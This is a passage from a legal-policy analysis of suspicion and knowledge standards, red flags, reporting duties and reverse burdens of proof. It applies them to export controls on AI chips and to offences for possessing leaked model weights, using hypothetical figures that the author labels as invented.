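"Reasonable grounds to suspect" means that there are facts that would make a sensible person suspicious. This standard protects customers from a nervous or prejudiced supplier, but it can also apply to a supplier that should have been suspicious and wasn't. The reporting duty for banks in the UK's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 covers both actual suspicion and reasonable grounds for it, so a banker can commit an offence by ignoring either. American banks must similarly report a transaction of $5,000 or more if they know, suspect or have "reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime.

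American export law mostly uses "knowledge" as the trigger, but defines it broadly. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), as quoted by the law firm MassPoint, knowledge includes "awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning the facts. The EAR treats "reason to know" as equivalent to "knowledge", but elsewhere in American law it often means having information from which a reasonable person would draw the conclusion, even if the person who had it did not.

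The table applies each standard to one question, whether a tenant of the Malaysian data centre has a Chinese parent.

| Standard | Legal source | What the operator might have |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | *Da Silva* | A real thought that the parent may be Chinese, with little to support it |
| Reasonable grounds to suspect | Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 | Invoices that go to an office in Shenzhen |
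| Reason to know | General American usage | Documents on file that identify the parent, which nobody has read together |
| Awareness of a high probability | EAR | A strong hint from the tenant's director, after which the operator stopped asking |
| Actual knowledge | EAR | A share register that names the parent |

English civil courts use a concept similar to wilful avoidance, called blind-eye knowledge. In a 2001 shipping case that *Da Silva* quotes, Lord Scott required a suspicion "firmly grounded and targeted on specific facts" and a deliberate decision not to confirm it. General unease about foreign tenants is therefore not enough, but an operator probably has blind-eye knowledge if, after seeing the invoices, it tells its sales staff not to ask about a particular tenant's parent company.

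A drafter also has to choose what the supplier must suspect or know. Commerce's 2024 proposal for cloud providers set a threshold not much higher than suspicion, although it required a report only on "knowledge". According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024), the provider needed only to know of a transaction that "results or could result" in a large model with "potential capabilities" for cyberattacks.

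### Matching the standard to the consequence

Suppose that a measure does damage *c* when someone applies it to a harmless person, and good *b* when someone applies it to a harmful one. If *p* is the probability that the person is harmful, the measure does more good than damage on average when:

p × b > (1 − p) × c

Rearranging gives:

p > c / (b + c)

A harmless customer can answer a supplier's question with an email. If the good from questioning a harmful customer is 1,000 times that inconvenience, the required probability that the customer is harmful is 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1 per cent, and the supplier might as well question everybody. If the good from refusing a harmful customer is 20 times the harm from refusing a harmless one, the required probability is about 5 per cent. The maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer makes *c*,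 the harm of acting against an innocent person, ten times *b*, the good of acting against a guilty one, which gives 91 per cent. Courts don't attach percentages to legal standards of suspicion and proof, but the formula shows why a heavier consequence needs a higher standard.

Any specific, unexplained sign can justify a closer look. Lord Devlin, whom the Court of Appeal also quotes, placed suspicion "at or near the starting point of an investigation". If the law required good evidence before the supplier could ask a question, the supplier would be unable to collect that evidence.

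**A report** puts the customer's name in a government file, perhaps for years, but doesn't cut off its service. "Reasonable grounds to suspect" is a suitable standard for reporting, because the supplier then has to state facts that an official can check. If suspicion alone were enough, an employee could report a customer on a hunch.

**A refusal** denies the customer the service, and the customer may have no way to appeal a private company's decision. The supplier should therefore refuse only if it still has reasonable grounds for suspicion after making inquiries. Cutting off a service that is already running, such as the hospital's diagnostic model, does more damage. Except in an emergency, the supplier should do so only if it is aware of a high probability that its suspicion is correct or has an official order.

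Officials normally need a judge's approval before they search a place. An American warrant requires probable cause, meaning facts that make it reasonable to believe the place contains evidence of a crime.

**A conviction** should normally require actual knowledge or awareness of a high probability. The need for proof beyond reasonable doubt does not justify accepting less, because it gives a defendant little protection if prosecutors have to prove only a passing suspicion. In *Da Silva*, they had to prove only that the defendant suspected.

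A low threshold is defensible when the measure imposes little burden, can be reversed, and could prevent very great harm. The term *b* includes only the harm that the measure would prevent. Without that limit, anyone could abuse the formula by imagining a catastrophe large enough to outweigh everything else. Refusing to rent 16 chips to someone who can rent them from another provider, for example, prevents very little harm. Even a very large *b* would not make it fair to punish a person for what somebody else might do.

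The 2024 proposal also included intermediate measures. According to Gibson Dunn, it told providers to set terms for using an account while they were still verifying the customer's identity, such as restricted permissions or closer monitoring. The Commerce Secretary could restrict or ban accounts on "reasonable grounds" for concluding that a foreign person was carrying out malicious cyber activity, a stricter standard than reasonable grounds for suspicion. The Secretary also had to consider the damage to legitimate business, and each restriction would expire after a year unless Commerce extended it.

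### What a red flag requires

A red flag is a listed sign that a transaction may be unlawful. BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* tells exporters how to use red flags when a rule depends on their knowledge. An exporter that sees no red flag may rely on what the customer says. If it sees one, it must ask about the end use, end user or destination, then reassess everything it has learned. If the answers don't remove the concern, it should refrain from the transaction or submit the facts to BIS in a licence application. It must not "self-blind" by discouraging customers or staff from sharing unfavourable information.

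A BIS training presentation lists the basic red flags. A customer may be reluctant to discuss the end use, order a product that doesn't fit its business, or turn down routine installation and training. The final destination may be a freight forwarder, a company that only arranges shipping. Squire Patton Boggs reports that BIS added eight red flags in a December 2024 rule on advanced chips and chipmaking. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS issued more for AI chips in May 2025, covering the transaction and the customer's behaviour.

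Following this guidance does not guarantee protection. BIS (2004) proposed an exporter safe harbour that would have incorporated the red flags, and also proposed deleting the sentence "This guidance does not change or interpret the EAR", but that sentence is still in the guidance.

The November 2026 remote-access rule gives much more force to one red flag, a data centre's refusal to describe its customers. According to Katten, a chip supplier that encounters this flag is presumed to have knowledge unless it resolves the flag before shipping. The rule nominally requires knowledge, but a supplier can be treated as knowing merely because it failed to get an answer. Morrison Foerster says the test applies at the time of the transaction, so what a supplier learns later should not make an earlier shipment unlawful.

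To resolve a flag, a supplier should find an explanation, check it against something the customer does not control, and keep a record. The customer's bare assurance is not enough, because the flag is a reason to doubt that assurance. These signs could apply to compute and weights:

| Sign | Possible innocent reason | What could resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| The customer hides its owner behind a holding company | An investor wants privacy | A share register, or an independent auditor's certificate |
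| Several new accounts share a payment card, each just below the threshold | Departments of one university order separately | Adding the accounts together and checking them as one customer |
| A hospital that says it will run one small model asks for 2,000 chips | It also plans to train a model on its scans | A project plan and a named technical lead |
| A buyer orders 1,000 H100s for a site without the 700 kilowatts they need | A new power connection is on its way | The utility's contract, or a visit |
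| A customer uploads weights that match no published model | It trained the model itself | Training records, or the developer's confirmation |
| A server that stores closed weights sends out terabytes overnight | A scheduled backup | The backup log and the destination's owner |

Warning signs differ greatly in strength. If a file's hash matches that of a known leaked model, the host can be almost certain what the file is, but not that the customer knows what it is. Payment through an intermediary is very weak evidence.

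### The European rule on explosives precursors

*Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which has applied since February 2021, covers chemicals that can be used to make explosives but that most buyers want for ordinary reasons. Hydrogen peroxide, for example, is used to bleach hair, but terrorists have also made bombs with it.

The regulation has two lists. Above a stated concentration, chemicals on the stricter list, such as hydrogen peroxide, are "restricted", and members of the public may not buy, import, possess or use them. Anyone may buy chemicals on the other list, such as acetone, but sellers must report suspicious transactions. This duty also covers chemicals on the stricter list, at any concentration.

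The European Union chose a list for each chemical by considering how threatening it is, how much of it people trade, and whether a lower concentration would still work for ordinary uses while being much less useful for a bomb. For computing power, the number of chips could serve the same purpose as concentration. Model weights have no obvious equivalent because a diluted copy of a model does not work, although a smaller model may be good enough for a hospital.

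European Union member states may license members of the public to hold some restricted chemicals above the ordinary concentration limit, up to a higher limit. The licensing authority considers the applicant's need, the alternatives, any criminal record and the storage arrangements, and a licence lasts at most three years. Member states cannot license four chlorates and perchlorates, because the European Union found no legitimate public use for them above the ordinary limit.

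Businesses with a professional need can buy restricted chemicals without a licence. The seller must ask for identification, company details and the intended use, and judge whether that use fits the customer's trade. The seller can rely on the same check for a year unless a new order differs significantly from earlier ones, and must keep the records for 18 months. Under a similar rule, the hospital could rent chips with one check a year.

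The regulation defines a suspicious transaction as one where there are "reasonable grounds, after taking account of all relevant factors, for suspecting" an intention to make explosives illegally. Sellers must look at all the circumstances, and in particular at whether the customer:

- seems unclear about the intended use;
- seems unfamiliar with that use or can't explain it plausibly;
- wants unusual quantities, combinations or concentrations;
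- won't prove their identity, address or professional status;
- insists on an unusual method of payment, such as a large amount of cash.

The seller then has 24 hours to tell a national contact point, which must be open day and night. The seller must also report attempted purchases, and identify the customer if it can. Reporting is therefore compulsory when there are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but the seller can decide whether to refuse the sale, which is the more damaging step.

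The 24 hours start when the seller considers the transaction suspicious, so they never start if the seller doesn't consider the question. The regulation therefore requires sellers to have procedures for detecting suspicious transactions and to train their sales staff, and inspectors check that they do. Online marketplaces must also detect and report suspicious transactions, but the European Union says they should not be liable for those they miss if their procedures were reasonable. Fecc (2024), the European association of chemical distributors, has published a version of the Commission's guidelines for sellers and authorities.

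The system suits chip rentals better than downloads. A chemical seller deals with customers each time they buy more, as a data centre does when a tenant rents more capacity. Someone downloading open weights may connect to the website only once, and anonymously. A 24-hour deadline is also short enough to allow a weeks-long training run to be interrupted, but a thief can copy a weights file many times in a day.

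The regulation's existence also does not show that it prevents attacks. The European Union adopted it because the controls in the 2013 version had "not adequately prevented criminals from acquiring" these chemicals. The Commission had until February 2026 to evaluate the replacement.

### How many flags are right

Take 10,000 customers, 10 of whom are harmful. Suppose a flag catches 90 per cent of the harmful customers and wrongly marks 1 per cent of the rest. It marks 9 harmful customers and about 100 harmless ones, so only 9 of the 109 flags, or 8 per cent, are right. The result depends mainly on the rate of wrong marks:

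| Harmless customers wrongly marked | Total flags | Correct flags | Share that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,008 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 5% | 509 | 9 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 109 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 19 | 9 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9 | 90% |

Catching more of the harmful customers helps much less. If the flag caught all 10 of them and still marked 1 per cent of the others, 9 per cent of flagged customers would be harmful.

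If a provider must refuse service to every customer it flags, about 100 harmless customers lose access to chips so that the provider can stop 9 harmful ones. With an error rate of 10 per cent, nearly 1,000 harmless customers lose access. The rule is reasonable only when harmless customers are very rarely flagged or the harm is extreme.

Now suppose that the provider makes inquiries first, and clears 95 per cent of the harmless customers it flagged but also mistakenly clears one of the harmful ones. About 5 harmless and 8 harmful customers remain, so refusing those customers would be right about 62 per cent of the time. Refusing everyone without inquiry would stop one more harmful customer but turn away 95 more harmless ones. At three hours per inquiry, the 109 inquiries would take one employee about eight weeks. The provider can make new customers wait for their chips in the meantime, which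 gives it most of the safety of a refusal while burdening them much less.

Inquiries also show a provider how accurate its flag is. If it refuses every flagged customer, it never finds out which ones were harmless, so it can keep using a useless flag for years.

### Over-reporting, nationality and tipping off

Banks report too much when the law punishes only missed cases, and compute providers would have the same incentive. Suppose that filing a report costs a provider $500 and that it will eventually be fined for every harmful customer it failed to report. Among the customers whom the 1 per cent flag did not mark, about 1 in 9,900 is harmful. If the fine is $1 million, each unflagged customer the provider doesn't report costs it about $100 in fines on average, so it reports only the 109 flagged customers. If the fine is $10 million, that average rises to about $1,000, which is more than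 the cost of a report, so the provider reports all 10,000 customers.

One remedy is to set different thresholds for the duty and the penalty. The duty to report could begin at reasonable grounds to suspect, with a fine only for a provider that knowingly failed to report or had no proper procedures. The law should also protect a provider that looked into a flag, honestly dismissed it and recorded why. This protection would be consistent with *Da Silva*, where the Court of Appeal said a jury might need careful directions about a defendant who had suspected something and then honestly put the suspicion aside.

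A red flag can also be based on a customer's nationality. The diffusion rule would have added one for cloud companies that helped to train a controlled model. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the flag applied to any customer with its headquarters or ultimate parent outside a group of trusted countries, even if the customer had done nothing suspicious. The provider would only have had to ask whether the customer meant to export the model and, if so, apply for a licence or tell the customer to apply.

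Flagging customers by the location of their headquarters is defensible when the law depends on where a company is based, as the November rule does, but flagging them by a director's name or passport is not. Checking flagged customers more often can also make the flag look justified when it isn't. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 customers have Chinese directors, and 5 per cent of customers in both groups have some irregularity in their paperwork. A provider that checks all 500 but only a tenth of the others will find about 25 irregularities in the first group and 48 in the second. A third of the problems it finds will then come from a twentieth of its customers, although that group is no worse than the rest. Randomly sampling both groups at the same rate would expose the error.

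Tipping off is harder to avoid, because the provider usually has to question the customer to resolve a flag. A guilty customer may then delete its files or move to another provider. The European Union's regulation does not forbid sellers from telling a buyer about a report, though it lets authorities delay telling a licence holder about a suspension if doing so would endanger an investigation. Providers can reduce the problem by putting the same questions to every customer of a given size, so that customers cannot tell from the questions whether they are under suspicion. When the grounds for suspicion are already strong, the provider should report first and let officials decide whether it may ask more.

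A compute provider that has reported a customer then needs to know whether to keep serving them. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act, a British bank can report a transaction and ask for consent to carry it out, and may proceed if the authorities do not refuse within seven working days. A compute law could copy this procedure, but the wait may be too long for a training run, because 758 H100s running at full speed for a week could get nearly halfway to the draft superintelligence treaty's limit on training. For large training jobs, the law could give officials 24 hours to answer and let the provider pause the job if they don't, since the developer can resume from its last saved copy.

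## Who has to prove what

In a criminal trial, the prosecution must normally prove every part of the offence beyond reasonable doubt. The best-known English statement of this rule is in *Woolmington v DPP* (1935). A farm labourer had shot his wife and said that the gun went off by accident. The trial judge told the jury that the defendant had to satisfy them that the shooting was an accident. The House of Lords quashed his conviction because the prosecution should have had to prove that he fired deliberately.

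Parliament can make exceptions to the rule that the prosecution must prove guilt. These exceptions, called reverse burdens, are common in possession offences because prosecutors can easily show that someone had a thing but often can't show what it was for. A legal burden makes the defendant prove a fact on the balance of probabilities, meaning it is more likely than not to be true. An evidential burden only makes the defendant produce or point to enough evidence to put the fact in question. The prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

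### Three rules applied to one defendant

Suppose the police find a leaked frontier model on a man's computer. He says he wanted it to test his employer's defences, and an old message shows him suggesting such a test to a colleague. The verdict depends on how convincing the jury finds his explanation and on who has to prove his purpose.

| The jury's view | Prosecution must prove a criminal purpose | Evidential burden on him | Legal burden on him |
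|---|---|---|---|
| There is no evidence of his purpose either way | Acquit | Convict | Convict |
| His explanation is 40% likely to be true | Acquit | Acquit | Convict |
| His explanation is 60% likely to be true | Acquit | Acquit | Acquit |
| He certainly had a criminal purpose | Convict | Convict | Convict |

The second row shows the problem with a legal burden. The jury has to convict a man even though it thinks there is a four in ten chance that he is innocent. If it tried 100 such defendants and its estimates were accurate, it would convict 40 innocent people.

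An evidential burden is much lighter. The defendant's own testimony is usually enough to meet it, but an unsupported suggestion from his lawyer is not. The main effect is that the prosecution does not have to disprove explanations that nobody has offered.

### Three British possession offences

Section 4 of the Explosive Substances Act 1883 applies to anyone who knowingly has an explosive in circumstances that give rise to "a reasonable suspicion" that it is not for "a lawful object". The person is guilty "unless he can show" that the object was lawful, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. The courts treat this as a legal burden of proof on the defendant. In *R v Copeland* (2020), a man who had made small amounts of a high explosive at home said that he was experimenting out of curiosity. The Supreme Court held, by three to two, that private experiment and self-education could be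 a lawful object. Under a similar law on model weights, someone who kept a leaked model out of curiosity might have a defence, but would have to prove that curiosity was the reason.

Section 57 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to possess an article in circumstances that raise a reasonable suspicion of a terrorist purpose. The defendant has a defence if he can "prove" that he had no such purpose, but section 118 leaves the legal burden with the prosecution. Once the defendant produces evidence "sufficient to raise an issue", the prosecution must disprove the defence beyond reasonable doubt. Parliament added section 118 after senior judges criticised an earlier version of the offence for undermining the presumption of innocence.

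Computer files count as articles under section 57. In *R v Zafar* (2008), the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of several young men who had extremist material on their computers. The court required a direct connection between the article and an intended act of terrorism, so suspecting the holder of dangerous opinions was not enough. Under the same reading, prosecutors would have to connect a file of model weights directly to a planned attack.

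The newest of the three offences is the closest precedent for weights because it covers a type of computer file, templates for 3D-printed firearms. Section 52 of the *Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act 2025* makes it an offence to possess a "relevant article" in circumstances that raise a reasonable suspicion that someone will use it in connection with a serious offence. The other relevant articles are pill presses, devices for filling capsules and hidden compartments in vehicles.

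A template is any document that "may be used" with a 3D printer to produce any part of a firearm, and a document includes information recorded in any form. That definition covers a file for a pistol grip, so the law relies on the requirement of suspicion to separate dangerous holders from harmless ones. Defendants have a defence if they "did not intend or suspect" that anyone would use the article in a serious offence, and they bear an evidential burden in raising it. The maximum sentence is five years. The Act received royal assent in December 2025, but the offence was still not in force in May 2026.

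Ministers can add an article to the list by regulation if they consider there is a significant risk of people using it in serious crime. A government could therefore try to extend the offence to leaked model weights without a new Act of Parliament.

The presumption of possession should be changed before it is applied to model weights. If an article was on premises that the accused occupied or habitually used, the court may assume that the accused possessed it, unless there is evidence that they didn't know about it or had no control over it. This works for a pill press in a garage, but a university's server room contains files belonging to hundreds of people, and many staff use the building every day. If one student stored a leaked model there, the court could start by assuming that the university possessed it. Evidence that the university didn't know about the model would put the burden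 back on the prosecution, but it would be more sensible to base the assumption on who could open the file.

Parliament took the same approach in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, for electronic devices that thieves use to steal cars. That offence was not yet in force in July 2026. Under the Act, the defendant raises the defence that they did not intend or suspect a crime, and the prosecution must disprove it. The committee debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2025) includes a correct explanation of this rule, but Auto Express' *Keyless car theft tech* wrongly told readers that people found with such a device would have to "prove" the defence.

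The mistake is understandable, because the ordinary meanings of "show" and "prove" don't indicate which kind of burden applies. The 1883 Act uses "show" for a legal burden, while the 2000 Act uses "prove" for a burden that turns out to be evidential. A drafter should set out the standard in full, as section 52 does.

Parliament can also leave the whole burden of proof on the prosecution by making intent part of the offence, as it did in a recent knife offence, *Possession of weapon with intent to use unlawful violence etc*. This differs from putting an evidential burden on the defendant mainly when the defendant stays silent, because once a defendant gives evidence of an innocent purpose, the prosecution has to prove a guilty state of mind under either rule.

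### When courts accept a reverse burden

The European Convention on Human Rights protects the presumption of innocence, but the European Court of Human Rights has allowed exceptions. In *Salabiaku v France* (1988), a man collected a locked trunk at a Paris airport that turned out to contain ten kilograms of cannabis. French customs law presumed people liable for smuggled goods in their possession unless they could show something like an unavoidable error. The court found no violation, because the French judges had examined the evidence and had not applied this presumption automatically. It required states to keep such presumptions "within reasonable limits" that take into account what is at stake for the defendant and preserve the rights of the defence.

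British courts have applied this as a test of proportionality. The defendant in *R v Lambert* (2001) was carrying a bag containing two kilograms of cocaine and said he didn't know what was in it. On its ordinary reading, the statute required him to prove this. Most of the judges in the House of Lords thought that this legal burden was disproportionate for an offence with a maximum sentence of life, since the jury would have to convict him even if it thought he might well have been duped. They read the word "prove" as imposing only an evidential burden, but Lambert still lost because his trial took place before the Human Rights Act came into force and the Act did not apply to it.

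*Sheldrake v DPP* (2004) decided two appeals in opposite ways. Sheldrake was drunk in his parked car, and the law let him escape conviction if he proved that he was not likely to drive. The House of Lords upheld this legal burden because the danger was real, the penalty was modest, and Sheldrake knew better than anyone what he had planned to do. The other appeal concerned membership of a banned terrorist group, which carried up to ten years in prison. A defendant could escape conviction by proving that he had joined before the ban and had taken no part in the group's activities since. The judges reduced this to an evidential burden by three to two. Lord Bingham observed that terrorist organisations do not produce minutes or records that a defendant could rely on.

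A long maximum sentence does not always rule out placing a legal burden on the defendant. In *R v Johnstone* (2003), the House of Lords upheld one for traders accused of selling counterfeit goods, who faced up to ten years in prison. Traders know that counterfeits exist and can choose reputable suppliers, whereas investigators would struggle to prove what a dishonest trader believed. A commercial data centre is in a similar position if the law requires it to know its customers, but a person who downloaded a file at home is not.

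Canada's leading case is *R v Oakes* (1986). The police found David Oakes with eight one-gram vials of hashish oil and about $620 in cash. Under the statute, once the prosecution had proved possession, he had to prove that he did not intend to sell the drug. The Supreme Court struck the provision down. It held that a limit on a constitutional right must serve an important objective, be rationally connected to it, restrict the right as little as possible and not do disproportionate harm. The reverse burden failed on rational connection, because possessing a tiny amount of a drug is no basis for inferring that someone intends to sell it.

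The reasoning in *Oakes* poses a particular problem for controls on weights. A legislature could limit a presumption of intent to traffic drugs to large quantities, but a court cannot infer a holder's purpose from the number of copies of a model.

### The American test and the base rate

American courts take a more statistical approach to presumptions, asking whether the proven fact makes the presumed fact likely. *Tot v. United States* (1943) concerned a federal law that let a jury presume that a gun found with someone convicted of a violent crime had reached him through interstate commerce. The Supreme Court rejected the presumption because it found no rational connection between having the gun and how it had arrived.

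*Leary v. United States* (1969) made the test more precise. Customs officers had found marijuana in Timothy Leary's car, and a statute allowed the jury to infer from his possession that he knew the drug had been illegally imported. The Supreme Court required "substantial assurance" that the presumed fact was "more likely than not" to follow from the proved one. It accepted that most marijuana came from abroad but found too little evidence that most users knew this.

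In *County Court of Ulster County v. Allen* (1979), the police stopped a car carrying three men and a 16-year-old girl and saw two large handguns in her open handbag. New York law allowed the jury to infer that everyone in the car possessed the guns. The Supreme Court upheld the men's convictions by five votes to four. Because the jury was free to reject the inference, the court judged it on the facts of the case, including the size of the guns and how easily the men could reach them. A presumption that the jury must accept has to be sound in general. If it is the only basis for a finding of guilt, it is not enough that the presumed fact is more likely than not to be true.

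A presumption that people who hold a model intend to misuse it would fail this test, which requires the presumed fact to be true more than half the time. At the earlier base rate of 10 harmful holders in 10,000, the presumption would be right 0.1 per cent of the time. If it applied only to people who had removed the model's refusals, it would still be right in fewer than 4 per cent of cases. Even for the leaked model, with 30 harmful holders in 100, it would usually be wrong.

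A cluster's size alone is also weak evidence of illegal training. Suppose a country has 500 clusters above 12 million TPP and 5 of them are running prohibited training. A presumption of illegal training based on size would be right 1 per cent of the time. If 4 of those 5 were among 20 clusters that the owners had failed to register, a presumption based on both size and non-registration would be right 20 per cent of the time, which would justify an inspection but not a presumption of guilt.

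Presumptions about knowledge are much easier to justify than presumptions about purpose. If 90 of the 100 people with the leaked model downloaded it from a post that named it, a jury could reasonably infer that a given holder knew which model it was. An operator running 758 H100s almost certainly knows they are there. A drafter can therefore use a presumption to help prove possession, but purpose will have to be proved with other evidence.

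All these figures are invented, and *Leary* suggests that a court would want real ones.

American law offers another way to shift the burden. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the Supreme Court let a state require a defendant to prove an affirmative defence, a separate excuse that does not contradict any part of the offence. A legislature could therefore punish anyone who knowingly possesses leaked weights and let the defendant prove that he was an authorised tester. The law would not presume anything about his purpose, so the *Leary* test would not apply. The Court warned that there are limits on redefining crimes this way. The method also revives the older objection to punishing possession for its own sake.

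### Presumptions that bind companies

A regulator can also presume a fact when deciding which duties a company has. The usual result is a licence application or a lost sale, so a presumption that would be unfair in a criminal trial may be reasonable here if the company can easily rebut it.

#### The foundry presumption

A foundry makes chips that other companies design, and another firm may then package them. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that foundries had struggled to detect customers who misrepresented how powerful their chips would be. In 2024, for example, a chip that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC had made for a Chinese design company turned up in an AI processor from Huawei, which is under American sanctions.

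In January 2025, BIS stopped relying on the designer's word. Its rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), applies to logic chips made with processes of about 16 nanometres or finer. As ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains, BIS presumes that a foundry or packaging company exporting such a chip is exporting a controlled one, designed or marketed for data centres. The original rule gave the exporter three ways to overcome the presumption:

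- The designer is on BIS's approved list or has temporary authorised status.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company confirms that the chip is below that limit, or below a somewhat higher one that applies from 2027 to chips without high-bandwidth memory.

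An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so a false description would be easy to expose. According to Wilson Sonsini, a government committee decides which designers to approve, considering factors including their compliance record, ability to prevent misuse of computing resources and relationships with other companies. An April 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the deadline for designers to apply to 31 December 2026. After that date, a designer that has applied can keep its authorised status for only 180 days.

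Most chips made with these processes go into phones, computers and other ordinary products, so the presumption is probably false more often than true and would fail the test in *Leary*. It is still defensible as a rule for foundries, because they can easily count transistors and are hard to deceive about the result.

In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the presumption harder to overcome. BIS says it reduced the number of ways to overcome it for chip designers in places where advanced AI chips need a licence. Morrison Foerster says the change affects designers without approved or authorised status, and that the location of a designer's ultimate parent can matter as well as its own. An accurate transistor count may no longer be enough for these designers, and they may need BIS's approval instead. This gives the government more oversight of who designs advanced chips,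 but it weakens the original justification for the presumption, which was that an honest company could rebut it with a measurement.

#### The withheld-information presumption

The November rule also presumes that a supplier knows of a prohibited use if the data centre does not provide information about its customers. The supplier has to rebut this with information that only the data centre has. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) notes that the presumption applies whether the data centre refuses to provide the information or is unable to. A data centre that never asked who owned its customers therefore creates the same problem for its supplier as one that is hiding them.

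To rebut the presumption, the supplier can obtain the customer records, have an auditor check them, or otherwise establish that no covered company will get more than 12 million TPP. Katten recommends contracts that prohibit use and resale by covered companies and give the supplier the right to audit, suspend and terminate. These clauses make the records easier to get, but a promise alone does not show who the customers are.

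Silence is weaker evidence when more innocent data centres also refuse to answer. Suppose 10 of 100 data centres supply covered companies above the threshold, and 8 of those 10 refuse. If 5 of the other 90 also refuse, 8 of the 13 refusals, or 62 per cent, come from those suppliers. If 20 of the 90 refuse because of privacy laws or poor records, the figure falls to 29 per cent. The presumption should become more accurate as honest data centres learn that they must answer to get chips. BIS could speed this up by accepting an auditor's certificate, which would leave fewer innocent reasons to refuse.

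This presumption should not be enough to convict a supplier of a crime. American prosecutors have to prove that an exporter broke export law wilfully, and in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) the Supreme Court ruled that a presumption cannot relieve the prosecution of proving a defendant's state of mind. A jury could still consider the unanswered questions along with the other evidence.

#### The European presumption about powerful models

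The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities, and therefore treats it as posing systemic risks. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it. It must also test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

The developer can rebut the presumption by including with its notification "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally, does not pose such risks. It might submit benchmark results showing that the model is much weaker than its training suggests. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties remain.

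The developer should bear the burden of proof, since it has the training records and test results. But the presumption is likely to become less accurate. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and as those models are trained with more compute, a new model trained with just over 10²⁵ operations is less likely to match them. More developers should then be able to rebut the presumption, unless the Commission raises the threshold.

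### Who can produce the evidence

The case for shifting the burden of proof to holders is that they know why they have the weights or chips and can often prove it easily. A university has grant applications, project plans and a log of every job on its cluster. An investigator would need a warrant and a specialist to reconstruct the same facts. If the holder stays silent, the state may never find out what the chips were for. The Ministry of Justice's *Introducing or amending criminal offences or penalties* tells British officials not to create offences that are unlikely to be prosecutable, and a reverse burden is one way to make a possession offence workable. Under the same guidance, officials also consider whether civil measures would achieve the aim. Such measures are often the better option when the holder is a company.

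The case for making defendants prove a fact is strongest when the fact is documented. Anyone with a licence can easily produce it, whereas the prosecution would otherwise have to show that no licence existed. English law already makes defendants prove such facts. In *R v Edwards* (1975), a man accused of selling alcohol without a licence had to prove that he had one, even though the prosecution could have checked the official register. A drafter who bans possession "without a licence" may therefore place the legal burden of proof on the defendant without intending to.

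The case against placing a legal burden on the defendant is that many innocent people keep no records of their reasons. Someone who downloads a model to see what it can do rarely writes this down first, and it is hard to prove that one never meant any harm. A careful criminal can prepare a false project plan, so guilty defendants may find the burden easier to meet than innocent ones.

The effect is serious when most suspects are harmless. Take the 208 people who had stripped out a model's refusals, 8 of whom were harmful. If prosecutors charged all of them, and 90 per cent of the harmless people but none of the harmful ones could prove an innocent purpose, the courts would convict 20 innocent people and 8 guilty ones.

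Record-keeping can also cost more than it saves. If 10,000 holders each spend £50 a year keeping a log, the total is £500,000. If the police bring 10 cases a year and spend £20,000 establishing the purpose in each, the logs save the state at most £200,000. Record-keeping is much easier to justify for a few hundred large clusters, whose operators already keep logs to bill their customers.

It is therefore reasonable to place a legal burden on organisations for matters they already record, when the penalty is a fine or the loss of a licence. An individual who could go to prison should bear no more than an evidential burden about their purpose. The registration safe harbour for open-weight models needs neither burden, because the government keeps the register and can look up the holder.

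It is harder to prove when the 14-day period for reporting an unwanted file began, because hardly anyone records when they realised what a file contains. An evidential burden on the holder is suitable here too. If the holder gives evidence that they first opened the archive last week, the prosecution must prove that they knew earlier, for example from a search history or a log showing that the model had already run.

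### The leaked copy and the university

The person with the leaked copy has no evidence of purpose except his own account. The university has 1,000 H100s, good records and nothing suspicious about it. The rules affect them as follows:

| Rule | Person with the leaked copy | University |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution proves a criminal purpose | Acquitted unless there is evidence of a plan | Acquitted |
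| Legal burden, as in the 1883 Act | Convicted unless the jury thinks his account is probably true | Not guilty, since nothing is suspicious, and its records would prove a lawful purpose anyway |
| Evidential burden, as in the 2025 Act | Acquitted if he gives a plausible account that the prosecution can't disprove | Not guilty, for the same reason |
| American presumption of harmful purpose | Presumption fails, even at 30% | Presumption fails |
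| American affirmative defence of authorised testing | Convicted if he knew what the file was, unless he proves authorisation | Outside an offence about leaked weights |
| Foundry presumption | Does not apply | Applies to its foundry if it designs an advanced chip |
| Withheld-information presumption | Does not apply | Applies to its supplier if it is outside the United States and won't say who uses the cluster |
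| EU presumption at 10²⁵ operations | Does not apply to mere possession | Could apply if it trains a large model and releases it in the EU |

The regulatory presumptions are more likely to matter to the university than the criminal ones. At full speed, its chips would perform 10²⁵ operations in about four months, so the EU rule could apply if the university trained its own model, though the Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research. If the university rents spare capacity to visiting companies, it will need to know who owns those companies before it orders more chips.

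The choice of burden can decide the case against the person with the leaked copy. If he says he was curious and the jury is unsure whether to believe him, he would be convicted under the 1883 model but acquitted under the 2025 one. A legislature that wants to punish him even if he was only curious should make it an offence to knowingly keep the file after the 14 days, and require the prosecution to prove that he did. His reason for keeping it would then affect only the sentence.

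## Constitutional and statutory limits

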